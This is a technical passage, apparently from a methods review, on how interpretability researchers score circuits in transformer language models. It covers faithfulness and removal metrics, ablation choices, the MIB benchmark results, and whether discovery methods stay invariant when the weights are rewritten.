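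Minimality also depends on completeness. Replacing $C$ with $M$ in the minimality formula gives the effect of $v$ in the full model after the same removals. By the triangle inequality, the effects of $v$ in the circuit and in the full model differ by at most the sum of the completeness gaps at $K$ and at $K \cup \{v\}$. If the circuit is incomplete, a part can look essential just because its backup is missing from the circuit.

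For comparisons between tasks, it helps to rescale the scores so that the empty circuit gets 0 and the full model gets 1. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}.$$

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same scale for removal and call the result "kill":

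$$r(C) = \frac{F(M) - F(M \setminus C)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)} = 1 - f(M \setminus C).$$

The second equality follows from the definitions because the removal test is a keep-only test on everything outside the circuit. A researcher who implements the two tests separately can therefore check one against the other.

If the circuit and the rest of the model contributed additively, $f(C)$ and $r(C)$ would be equal, so any difference between them comes from interaction. The noising results for the 26 heads in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, where removing the circuit reduced performance more than removing every head did, give $f = 0.61$ and $r = 1.29$.

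### Scores outside the 0 to 1 range

The two ends of the scale provide a quick test of the code. Keeping every part of the network must reproduce the clean output. If the ablation replaces every edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, keeping nothing must reproduce the corrupted output.

The lower end depends on which parts the experimenter chooses to ablate. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so what they counted as the circuit included every MLP. The model could not do the task at all once they ablated every MLP after the first layer.

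The percentage recovered also depends on whether a paper subtracts the lower end of the range. In the country-and-capital task, the logit difference runs from −6.72 to 6.12. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 recovers 0% by the simple ratio $F(C)/F(M)$, but 52% by the rescaled formula.

The score $f$ can be below 0 or above 1. Suppose three parts add 3, 2 and −1 to the logit difference, and the empty circuit gives 0. The full model then gives 4. A circuit with only the two helpful parts gives 5, so it scores 1.25, and adding the harmful part lowers the score to 1. A circuit with only the harmful part scores −0.25.

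Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the Negative Name Movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. Random knockouts showed that the smaller circuit was still incomplete, which measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed.

A score based on KL divergence avoids overshoot. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains an agent to prune circuits in GPT-2 small and uses the score $1 - \text{KL}/\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$, where $\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every edge cut. The score cannot exceed 1, because any departure from the model's predictions lowers it. It can be negative if the circuit's predictions diverge from the model's more than the empty circuit's do.

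### Choices that move the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. The choice with the clearest meaning is the replacement value:

- Zero removes everything a part contributes, including information that is the same on every prompt. Later layers may rely on that constant part, so zeros can push the model into unusual states.
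- The mean over a set of prompts keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies.
- A resampled value comes from another prompt, as in noising. It also keeps what is constant, but brings in that prompt's own details.

Which edges belong in a circuit can depend on how the other edges are ablated. For example, in a compiled transformer that computes the fraction of x's so far in a string, one edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling this edge changes nothing, so the edge isn't needed under resampling, but zeroing it removes the position information and breaks the program. Earlier work compared the results of discovery methods that used resampling with the circuit defined by zero ablation, and the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit defined by resampling instead, all three methods recovered it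 perfectly.

Researchers must also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. In node-level evaluation, a node in the circuit can send its output to every other node in the circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the circuit lists, so it tests a more specific claim. Converting between the two is easy to get wrong. In one small benchmark model, the published graph had 30 edges, but reproducing the node-level circuit took 587, because keeping a node also keeps all its outgoing edges.

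The result also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 4/4.1, or 98%. The average of the ratios is (75% + 1,000%)/2, or 538%, because dividing by a number near zero inflates the second ratio. The ratio of averages is safer to report, but it lets errors on different prompts cancel.

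### The 87% figure

Miller and colleagues applied these choices to the indirect object circuit. The original 87% came from ablating nodes with mean values at the token positions that the circuit specifies and taking the ratio of averages.

| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Edges instead of nodes | substantially higher |
| Resampled values instead of means | lower, though not significantly for edges |
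| Ignoring the circuit's token positions | lower |
| Average of ratios instead of ratio of averages | substantially higher |
| More prompts behind each mean | higher |
| Only sentences that begin with the repeated name | higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as edges at specific positions, so the matching test also ablates edges at specific positions. The circuit's median score on this test was well over 100%. Some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores for the middle half of prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

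These results show that the 87% figure depends on the testing procedure as well as the circuit, not that the 26 heads are the wrong ones. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level of detail at which it is defined, by ablating individual edges if it consists of edges and treating token positions separately if it specifies them. The choice of replacement value depends on the task. Zeros suit a circuit that should include the decision to output a name at all, while means suit one that only has to choose the right name.

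### Hypothesis tests on published circuits

A score of 0.87 comes with no pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to supply one with three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points around one half.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, what remains of the model performs in a way that is statistically unrelated to the intact model's performance.
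- Minimality: removing any edge changes the output more than removing a presumably useless one. To get useless edges for comparison, they add a random path to the circuit and then delete one of its edges.

They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
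| Docstring completion, small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

A pass in the first two columns means only that the test did not detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the differences. A circuit that greatly overshoots on half the prompts and greatly undershoots on the other half would pass, while one that is very slightly worse on every prompt would fail.

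The minimality failures are useful for pruning circuits. Removing about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, or about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, caused no loss of faithfulness. As more edges were removed from the indirect object circuit, its faithfulness sometimes improved and sometimes worsened.

The four circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the two from small transformers were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. A large random circuit can be less faithful than a small circuit if it lacks even one essential edge. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model.

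The sampling method affects how hard random circuits are to outperform. A few dozen edges picked at random may not even connect the input to the output. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from whole input-to-output paths, which makes a fairer control.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the higher-scoring circuit is the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 tasks. Four of them, including the indirect object and greater-than tasks, use previously studied circuits in pretrained language models. The other ten come from InterpBench, a set of small models each trained to contain a known circuit.

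They ran four discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task, which produced 1,680 circuits. Besides edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG, they used ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and prunes those that matter little, and Edge-SP, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. All circuits for a task had the same size.

For each pair of circuits from the same method, they compared two measurements. The first, faithfulness, was the KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts. The second was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or, for greater-than, a valid later year) on 100 other prompts, always with resampled values outside the circuit. A misranking is a pair in which the circuit with better faithfulness does worse on the second measurement.

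| Circuits compared | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, pretrained models | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG, pretrained models | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC, pretrained models | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP, pretrained models | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| All methods, pretrained models | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| All methods, InterpBench | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

The column headings give the replacement value used to compute the faithfulness score. Using the logit difference or the difference in probabilities instead of KL hardly helped. Under resampling, their misranking rates were 16.4% and 17.6%, respectively.

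The resampling column is less worrying than it looks, because among misranked pairs the preferred circuit matched the model's answers only about 1 to 2 percentage points less often than the other circuit. Each circuit gave answers on 100 prompts with three resampled versions of each, so one point is three answers out of 300. Many of these reversals could be noise, or could reflect the ordinary difference between measuring probabilities and counting answers.

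Geng and colleagues also found larger losses among circuits they made by swapping edges or heads in and out of the known ones, without any discovery method. On the pretrained models, 333 of 2,879 misrankings under resampling led to a loss of at least 5 points, as did 10,607 of 16,234 under zero ablation.

Part of the rise under zero ablation occurs because the yardstick uses resampling. The result shows that zeros and resampled values favour different circuits, but it alone cannot show which choice is nearer to the model's mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their yardstick measures behaviour, not mechanism.

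Their explanation is that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs of the parts inside it. To test this, they took 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the intact model's signals to both circuits. In 96 cases, some choice of signals reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. In 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing inputs, typically the missing inputs to a single node, was enough. The rest of the model clearly affects the ranking, but the restored signals may also have given the circuits information they could not compute themselves.

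A slightly higher faithfulness score is no reason to prefer one circuit to another of the same size. Different circuits can even have equal scores.

### How MIB scores a discovery method

A discovery method usually produces a ranking of parts, from which one can cut circuits of any size. MIB therefore scores the whole ranking. It covers four tasks and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and uses values from a matched prompt for the ablations. It measures $f$ for circuits containing 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, then summarizes the curve in two ways:

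$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when the circuit performs better, even if it outperforms the full model. CMD, the circuit–model distance, measures any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. To compare node circuits with edge circuits, MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, which puts node-level methods at a disadvantage.

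Straight lines join the ten points, so half the weight in each score falls between 50% and 100% of the edges, and only a tenth falls below 10%. A method that recovers no performance until the circuit includes every edge gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings do about as badly, with CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75.

The definitions also imply that $\text{CMD} \ge |\text{CPR} - 1|$ for any single curve, but many published pairs of scores violate this bound. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, one method has a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. The two scores must come from different circuits, presumably one set chosen for positive effects and another for large effects of either sign. A method that does well on both scores may therefore not have found any single circuit that does.

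Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a summary score that averages faithfulness over the logarithm of circuit size, so that small circuits count for more, and gives no credit for faithfulness above 1. On one task, a ranking whose circuits worked even at the smallest sizes scored 0.76. A ranking whose circuits worked only at larger sizes and then exceeded a faithfulness of 1 scored 0.59, although it had the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD.

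### Where the MIB ranking stands

When MIB appeared in April 2025, EAP-IG with blended input embeddings was the best method on average by both scores. By November, entrants to a shared task had improved on it, according to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. These are results on the private test set:

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 indirect object | CPR, Qwen-2.5 multiple choice | CMD, GPT-2 indirect object | CMD, Qwen-2.5 multiple choice |
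|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Dropping edges with unstable signs | 1.89 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Averaging four methods gave the highest CPR, but its entrants submitted results for only three combinations of task and model. Dropping unstable edges covered more combinations and often gave a very low CMD, but on the multiple-choice task with Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

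Newer methods learn a ranking by ablating many sets of parts. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which parts to keep, and JuntaLearner, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, learns which parts do the most damage when removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two in October 2026 on all twelve combinations in the public test set. *Matryoshka attribution* had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored higher than the full model. JuntaLearner did much better on CMD, averaging 0.24 against 0.92, and removing the parts it selected did more damage.

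An average of 0.92 is worse than random, but the circuits may have been built for CPR, which rewards overshoot. JuntaLearner's 0.24 is much worse than the roughly 0.07 that EAP-IG averaged at launch. The newer comparison used nodes and a different test split, so the gap may be due more to the difference between nodes and edges than to the methods.

No method currently leads overall. CMD is the better metric when the goal is to explain what the model does, but on many tasks the good edge-level methods have such similar CMD scores that their ranking means little.

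### The smallest set of tests worth reporting

A removal score can be high simply because the circuit contains parts that many tasks need. On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on removal for four of five tasks. But on three of the five, removing its circuits damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one. Showing that a circuit is specific to its task therefore requires measuring how its removal affects a few other tasks.

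Any paper that presents a circuit should report at least the following:

1. The raw logit difference of the intact model and of the empty circuit, along with the parts ablated, the replacement values and the token positions.
2. The keep-only score as a ratio of averages, with its spread over individual prompts.
3. The remove-only score on the same scale.
4. Both scores for random circuits of the same size.
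5. The keep-only score again with a second kind of replacement value, such as means after resampling.

Khadka shows how informative the first four can be together. One circuit for a simple logic task kept 1,175 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. The circuit scored 0.83 alone, the model scored 0.04 without it, and a random circuit of the same size scored 0.00.

Removing the parts one at a time is necessary only to claim that the circuit is minimal. Claiming that it is complete requires knocking out whole classes of parts and searching greedily for the worst case, because random knockouts missed the largest gaps in the indirect object circuit.

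## Checking that the result survives a rewriting of the weights

Different sets of weights can compute the same function. If a researcher doubles every query in an attention head and halves every key, the attention scores and the model's outputs stay the same. If a discovery method then finds a different circuit, its result depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. The check is to rewrite a model's weights, confirm that the outputs have not changed, and run the method again to see whether it finds the same circuit.

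### Exact rewritings of a transformer

In the formulas below, each row of $X$ is the vector at one token position, and weight matrices multiply $X$ from the right.

The simplest rewriting changes the order of the parts. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with all their weights changes nothing. In an MLP, one applies the same permutation $P$ to the neurons' input weights, biases and output weights:

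$$W_1' = W_1 P, \qquad b_1' = b_1 P, \qquad W_2' = P^{\top} W_2.$$

Inside a head, queries and keys matter only through their dot products, and values matter only through what the output matrix turns them into. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give the general form. For any invertible matrices $M$ and $N$,

$$W_Q' = W_Q M, \quad W_K' = W_K M^{-\top}, \qquad W_V' = W_V N, \quad W_O' = N^{-1} W_O.$$

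The dot products become $X W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^{\top} X^{\top}$, where $M$ cancels. The query, key and value biases have to change along with their weight matrices. Each head can have its own $M$ and $N$, except that query heads sharing one key and value head must also share $M$ and $N$.

Many language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The rotation acts on pairs of coordinates, and $M$ has to commute with it. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) shows that only two changes remain possible within each pair: rotating the query and key by the same angle, and multiplying one by a positive number while dividing the other by it. For a head with 64 coordinates, this leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the freedom between value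 and output.

Some neurons also allow reciprocal scaling, in which one multiplies a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and divides its output weights by $c$. This works for ReLU because $\text{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\text{ReLU}(x)$. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that it also works for leaky ReLU, but that sigmoid neurons allow only reordering. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) classes GELU with sigmoid. The gated MLPs in Llama-style models multiply a nonlinear gate by a linear branch, so one can scale the linear branch whatever function the gate uses.

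Finally, one can rotate the residual stream. Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix. Everything that writes to the stream, including the embeddings, gets a factor of $R$, and everything that reads from it gets the inverse:

$$W_{\text{write}}' = W_{\text{write}} R, \qquad W_{\text{read}}' = R^{\top} W_{\text{read}}.$$

Skip connections carry the residual stream past each layer unchanged, so all layers must use the same rotation $R$, as van Nierop (2024) shows in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*. A separate rotation for each layer would require an extra matrix in every skip connection.

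Normalization limits which rotations are exact. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation does not change. But a learned gain $\gamma$ usually follows and multiplies each coordinate separately. With the gain in place, only some rotations are exact, as Han (2026) notes in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*. The remedy is to fold the gain into the next weight matrix first:

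$$\text{RMSNorm}_{\gamma}(X)\, W = \text{RMSNorm}_0(X)\, \text{Diag}(\gamma)\, W.$$

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which restricts $R$ to rotations that leave the all-ones vector unchanged. Li and Shen remove this restriction by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. Adding $\beta W$ to the next layer's bias then replaces LayerNorm's bias $\beta$.

Multiplying the whole residual stream by a constant preserves the model's output only approximately. Most implementations of normalization add a small number inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero, and this number does not scale with the stream. Rotations don't have this problem because they preserve the stream's length.

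### What has to stay the same

Suppose a rewriting changes an activation vector from $a$ to $Ga$, where $G$ is invertible. By the chain rule, the gradient $g$ changes by the inverse transpose, to $G^{-\top} g$. If $\delta$ is the change in activation between two prompts, then

$$(G\delta)^{\top} (G^{-\top} g) = \delta^{\top} G^{\top} G^{-\top} g = \delta^{\top} g.$$

For example, a ReLU neuron might have an activation of 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, with a gradient of 3. Multiplying its input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 changes the clean activation to 20 and the gradient to 0.3. Their product is still 6, even though each has changed by a factor of 10.

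Attribution patching therefore passes the check as long as it scores whole activation vectors. Integrated gradients pass too, because a linear map keeps a straight path straight. Exact patching passes because inserting $Ga_{\text{corrupted}}$ into the rewritten model has the same effect as inserting $a_{\text{corrupted}}$ into the original.

Scores for single coordinates generally do not survive a rewriting of the weights. For example, if a head's output changes by $(2, 0)$ between prompts and the gradient is $(3, 5)$, the two coordinates contribute 6 and 0. After a 45-degree rotation, the change is $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ and the gradient is $(-\sqrt2, 4\sqrt2)$, so the contributions are −2 and 8. The head's score is still 6, but taking the absolute value of each contribution before summing would give 6 before the rotation and 10 after it.

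This gives a reason to treat some things as nodes and not others. Rotating the residual stream keeps each attention head intact but mixes the stream's dimensions, so a circuit made of those dimensions has no fixed meaning. Neurons are safer because their activation function limits how the weights can be rewritten. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the rewritings ReLU allows are exactly those that map the neurons' positive axes onto one another. In an image model, they found fewer interpretable units after rotating the axes of a layer with ReLU, but not after rotating the axes of layers without it.

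Coordinate-by-coordinate comparisons of activations have the same weakness. Han rotated activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their squared distance from the originals rose to about 700,000, although the next layer could undo the rotation exactly. Similarity measures built from dot products between inputs showed no difference.

Zero ablation can also fail this check because of a head's value bias $b_V$. The head's attention weights sum to 1, so the bias adds the same vector, $b_V W_O$, at every position. Moving that vector into the layer's output bias subtracts it from the head's output but leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Zeroing the head then removes the vector from the original model but not from the rewritten one. Mean and resample ablation keep the vector in both models, so each method gives the same result before and after the rewriting.

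### Rescaled features and absolute thresholds

Transcoder features can also be rescaled. If $f$ is a ReLU, multiplying a feature's encoder vector and bias by $c > 0$ and dividing its decoder vector by $c$ leaves the transcoder's output unchanged. The feature's activation and every edge into the feature become $c$ times as large. The edges out of the feature do not change, because each contains the activation times the decoder vector.

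All edges into the feature grow by the same factor, so their normalized shares stay the same. The influence matrix, the completeness score and the replacement score depend only on those shares, so they don't change, and neither does the relative conservation residual.

An absolute cut-off breaks this invariance. In the running example, a feature has incoming edges of 3.1, −1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, which sum to 3.1. With $c = 0.001$, they become 0.0031, −0.0012, 0.0009 and 0.0003. A cut-off of 0.001, which *DifFRACT* uses, removes no edges from the first version and two from the second. The remaining edges in the second version sum to 0.0019 instead of 0.0031, a residual of 39%. Setting the cut-off as a share of each feature's total input avoids this, as does rescaling all features so that their decoder vectors have length 1 before applying a cut-off.

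The choice of units also affects training. The sparsity penalty $\lambda \sum_i a_i \|d_i\|$, which multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, does not depend on the units because the factors of $c$ cancel. Training can lower a penalty on activations alone by shrinking them and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, so researchers who use such a penalty usually fix the decoder lengths.

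Rescaling is not exact for transcoders that keep only the $k$ largest activations, because it can change which features are among the $k$. It becomes exact if the transcoder weights each activation by its decoder length when choosing the $k$.

### How far raw gradients move

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, measured what rewriting does to scores based on the gradients of weights. Researchers use such scores to decide which heads to prune. For each head, Kim multiplied the query matrix by $c$ and divided the key matrix by $c$, and did the same for the value and output matrices. If $p$ and $q$ are the squared gradient norms of the two matrices, the head's combined score afterwards is

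$$S(c) = \sqrt{p/c^2 + q\,c^2}.$$

A head's score has a minimum but no maximum as $c$ varies, so a suitable $c$ can make it arbitrarily large. Kim proves that choosing $c$ separately for each head can produce any ranking of the heads without changing the function. In one layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, this construction reversed the order of all 12 heads while no output logit changed by more than 0.000008.

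The main experiments used preset scales between 0.125 and 10, and compared the highest-scoring parts before and after rewriting:

| Models | Parts ranked by raw gradient | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Four types of text classifier | top 3 heads in a layer | 0.33 |
| Vision transformer | top 3 heads in a layer | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large | top 3 heads in a layer | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | top 3 heads in a layer | 0.50 |
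| TinyLlama | top 128 of 5,632 MLP channels | 0.35 |
| DistilBERT with a low-rank adapter | top 12 adapter components | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa with a low-rank adapter | top 12 adapter components | 0.33 |

An adapter is a small trainable addition to a frozen model, and here it consists of two matrices that affect the model only through their product. The classifiers' predictions never changed. The language models' top predictions changed in only one test, on GPT-2 large, at 0.05% of positions, which Kim attributes to rounding.

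On the text classifiers, three other scores picked the same top heads in all 66 tests: the effect of ablating the head, the product of each matrix's norm and its gradient's norm, and the raw gradient after Kim had rescaled each pair of matrices to have equal norms.

Changes in ranking sometimes had a large effect on the pruned model's accuracy. Kim ranked all 144 heads of an ELECTRA sentiment classifier and removed the lowest 22. The rankings before and after rewriting differed on only four of those heads, but accuracy after pruning was 50.92% with the original weights and 94.84% with the rewritten ones. There is therefore no reason to assume that the weights training happens to produce give the right ranking. On the vision transformer, removing the 22 highest-ranked heads left an accuracy of 15.75% with the original weights and 89.62% with the rewritten ones.

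These are stress tests. In DistilBERT, the average overlap was 0.51 for scales between 0.125 and 10, but 0.79 for scales between 0.5 and 2. Kim also measured the imbalance between paired matrices in eight public models, and equalizing them took scales of only 0.84 to 1.08. Even the mildest test used a much wider range, so the tests don't establish Kim's claim that variation of the size found in ordinary models is enough to change conclusions. The practical risk is greater for compressed models, since some compression methods deliberately rescale weights.

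These failures affect any circuit method that ranks parts by the size of a weight or gradient, but not attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the change in activation. Kim also proves a stronger result for pairs of matrices, such as value and output matrices, where any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between the two without changing their product. Deleting one coordinate between them can change the product by any amount above a fixed minimum, depending on the basis. The effect of removing "dimension 5" of a head's value vector therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of basis.

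*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) studies where language models hold information that they can report, and uses a rewriting of the model to decide which measurements to trust. The residual stream can be rescaled by a different factor at each depth without changing the model's function, provided that the skip connections include matching scale factors. Mazaheri therefore makes no claims based on quantities that depend on these factors, and measures everything after the final normalization, which removes them.

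A result that survives one kind of rewriting may not survive another. Bento's measure of how strongly a head can respond to position uses only products of query and key matrices, so changing the matrices in ways that preserve those products does not affect it. But adding the same constant to all of a token's attention scores can alter the measure even though it leaves the attention pattern unchanged, as Bento acknowledges.

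### Models from different training runs

Comparing two models that differ only in their random seed might seem to be a natural test of invariance. McCann studied this with nine training runs of Pythia-70m and several runs of a much smaller bracket-tracking model. For each model, McCann trained sparse autoencoders on one run's activations and applied them to the other runs. McCann measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for reconstruction no better than always guessing the average.

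On Pythia-70m, the average explained variance across runs was negative at every location from the third layer onward, and as low as −2.11. McCann then fitted a rotation between each pair of runs using one batch of text. Applying these rotations raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

High reconstruction is weak evidence that the runs contain the same model in rotated coordinates. On the bracket-tracking model, the autoencoders explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations, compared with 98% to 99% for rotated activations from another run. Much of the reconstruction could therefore come from matching the mean and covariance rather than individual features.

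Individual features agreed much less well. After rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activations in two Pythia runs was 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, whereas an exact rewriting would give 1. McCann also fitted a separate rotation at each location, but an exact rewriting uses the same rotation throughout the model.

The clearest evidence comes from McCann, who tried to predict ablation effects in one bracket-tracking run from those in another but failed, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69 after alignment. Ablation effects do not depend on coordinates, so an imperfect rotation cannot explain the mismatch, although an error in matching the heads could. The outputs were nearly identical for three of the four pairs. These runs probably do the same task in partly different ways.

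Attempts to average the weights of separately trained models also suggest that these models are not exact rewritings of each other. Li and Shen learned rewritings of both models that lower the loss along the straight line between their weights. Points on that line had almost no extra loss for language models with 160 million parameters, but the loss still increased slightly for models with billions of parameters. If one model were an exact rewriting of the other, the right alignment would make their weights identical and remove the increase entirely, but the search may have missed the best alignment.

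A difference between circuits from two training runs therefore does not mean the discovery method failed. Testing invariance requires rewriting the weights of a single trained model.

### Splitting one node into two

Some rewritings change the number of parts. Theus and colleagues point out that a head equals the sum of two heads with the same attention pattern, whose output matrices are $\alpha W_O$ and $(1 - \alpha) W_O$. One can also split a neuron with any activation function by copying its input weights and dividing its output weights between the copies.

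When a head is split into two copies that each write a fixed fraction of its output, the model's behaviour stays the same. Attribution patching correctly preserves the total score, because each copy has the same gradient as the original head. A head that scores 0.6 becomes two heads whose scores sum to 0.6. However, the split can change which heads the researcher includes in the circuit. With an equal split and a cut-off of 0.5, the original head would be included, but both copies score 0.3 and are left out.

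Exact patching can miss the head even when no cut-off is applied. Suppose a head contributes $h = 1$ on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the metric is the smaller of $2h$ and 1. Noising the whole head lowers the metric from 1 to 0. If the head is split into two equal copies, noising either one leaves $h = 0.5$ and the metric at 1, so both copies score zero. Noising them together still lowers the metric to 0, and this joint effect is what should survive a split.

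Splitting can also distort scores that use absolute values, because $\alpha$ does not have to lie between 0 and 1. In the running example, splitting the source of the 3.1 edge with $\alpha = 11$ gives edges of 34.1 and −31.0. These still sum to 3.1, but the error node's absolute share falls from 16% to 1.3%, so the graph looks better explained even though the explanation has not improved. An equal split would leave the share unchanged.

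One remedy is to group nodes before applying a cut-off, so that heads with nearly identical attention patterns, or features with nearly parallel encoder vectors, share one score. Counts such as "a circuit of 26 heads" still depend partly on how the model's computation is split among heads.

### How much invariance to require

Circuit discovery shouldn't have to satisfy implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for any two networks with the same outputs, because a circuit is supposed to describe how a network reaches its output. In the Mary and John example, one network might detect that John occurs twice and suppress his name, as GPT-2 small does. Another might count each name and choose the one that occurs once. The two networks could produce the same output for every sentence, but a method that found the same circuit in both would be wrong about at least one of them.

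We can require the circuit to follow a change of coordinates. If a rewriting turns head 3 into head 7, head 7 should replace head 3 throughout the circuit, with the same score. If the rewriting rotates the residual stream or rescales a neuron, only the numbers that describe the circuit's vectors and weights should change.

This narrower requirement also answers part of the objection that RelP violates implementation invariance by dividing credit differently for gates and attention weights. RelP satisfies coordinate invariance, because rescaling one factor by $c$ and the other by $1/c$ leaves both shares of the credit unchanged. A circuit may reasonably depend on whether a factor is a gate or an attention weight, since that is part of the implementation.

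Splitting a node into copies is a borderline case because the computation stays the same but the graph gains nodes. It therefore makes sense to require agreement only after adding the copies back together.

### A test procedure

1. **Prepare the model.** Turn off dropout, fold the normalization gains into the weights, and use at least 32-bit precision. Treat this version as the original.
2. **Rewrite the weights.** Rescale each head's query–key and value–output pairs, rescale neurons where the activation function allows it, reorder the heads, and rotate the residual stream. Apply each change separately first so that a failure has only one possible cause. Kim recommends ranges of 0.5 to 2, 0.25 to 4, and 0.125 to 10 for the scales. Powers of two are convenient because they normally cause no rounding error.
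3. **Compare the outputs.** Kim's code rejects a rewriting if any logit changes by more than 0.01 or if more than 0.1% of predictions change. For a circuit, it is sensible to require in addition that the metric changes by less than 0.1% of the total effect. As a control, rescale the queries without adjusting the keys, which should make this comparison fail.
4. **Rewrite any transcoders to match.** Training new ones would introduce other differences, since common training algorithms are themselves sensitive to coordinates. When Kim rescaled one pair of matrices, a single step of AdamW, a standard algorithm, changed their product in a noticeably different direction.
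5. **Run the discovery method again** with the same prompts, random seed and cut-offs, then translate the node labels back.
6. **Compare the scores and the circuits.** Node scores should agree to within 0.1% of the total effect. That is a generous tolerance, because the average norm-times-gradient scores in Kim's tests of text classifiers changed by no more than three parts per million. The two circuits should contain the same nodes and edges, except for any whose scores are within the tolerance of the cut-off.
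7. **Split a few important nodes** in the code and check that their joint effect is unchanged and that the circuit keeps at least one copy of each.

The pattern of failures usually indicates the cause. If a score grows or shrinks in proportion to $c$, the method is using an activation or gradient alone. If only the rotation changes the scores, the method is probably treating coordinates separately, for example by summing absolute values. If the scores agree but the circuits differ, the most likely cause is an absolute cut-off applied to quantities whose units have changed.

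## Checking that repeated runs find the same circuit

Rewriting the weights tests a discovery method while keeping the prompts and settings fixed. Another researcher studying the same behaviour would use other prompts and slightly different settings, so the last check varies these and compares the resulting circuits.

The bootstrap is the usual way to vary the prompts. It draws $N$ prompts at random with replacement from a dataset of $N$, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. Each resample imitates a fresh dataset of the same size. One can also generate new prompts, reword the old ones, or change a setting such as the replacement value. Changing the random seed matters only if the method uses randomness, for example to learn which edges to keep. All runs should use the same trained model, since separately trained networks may work differently.

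### Measuring overlap

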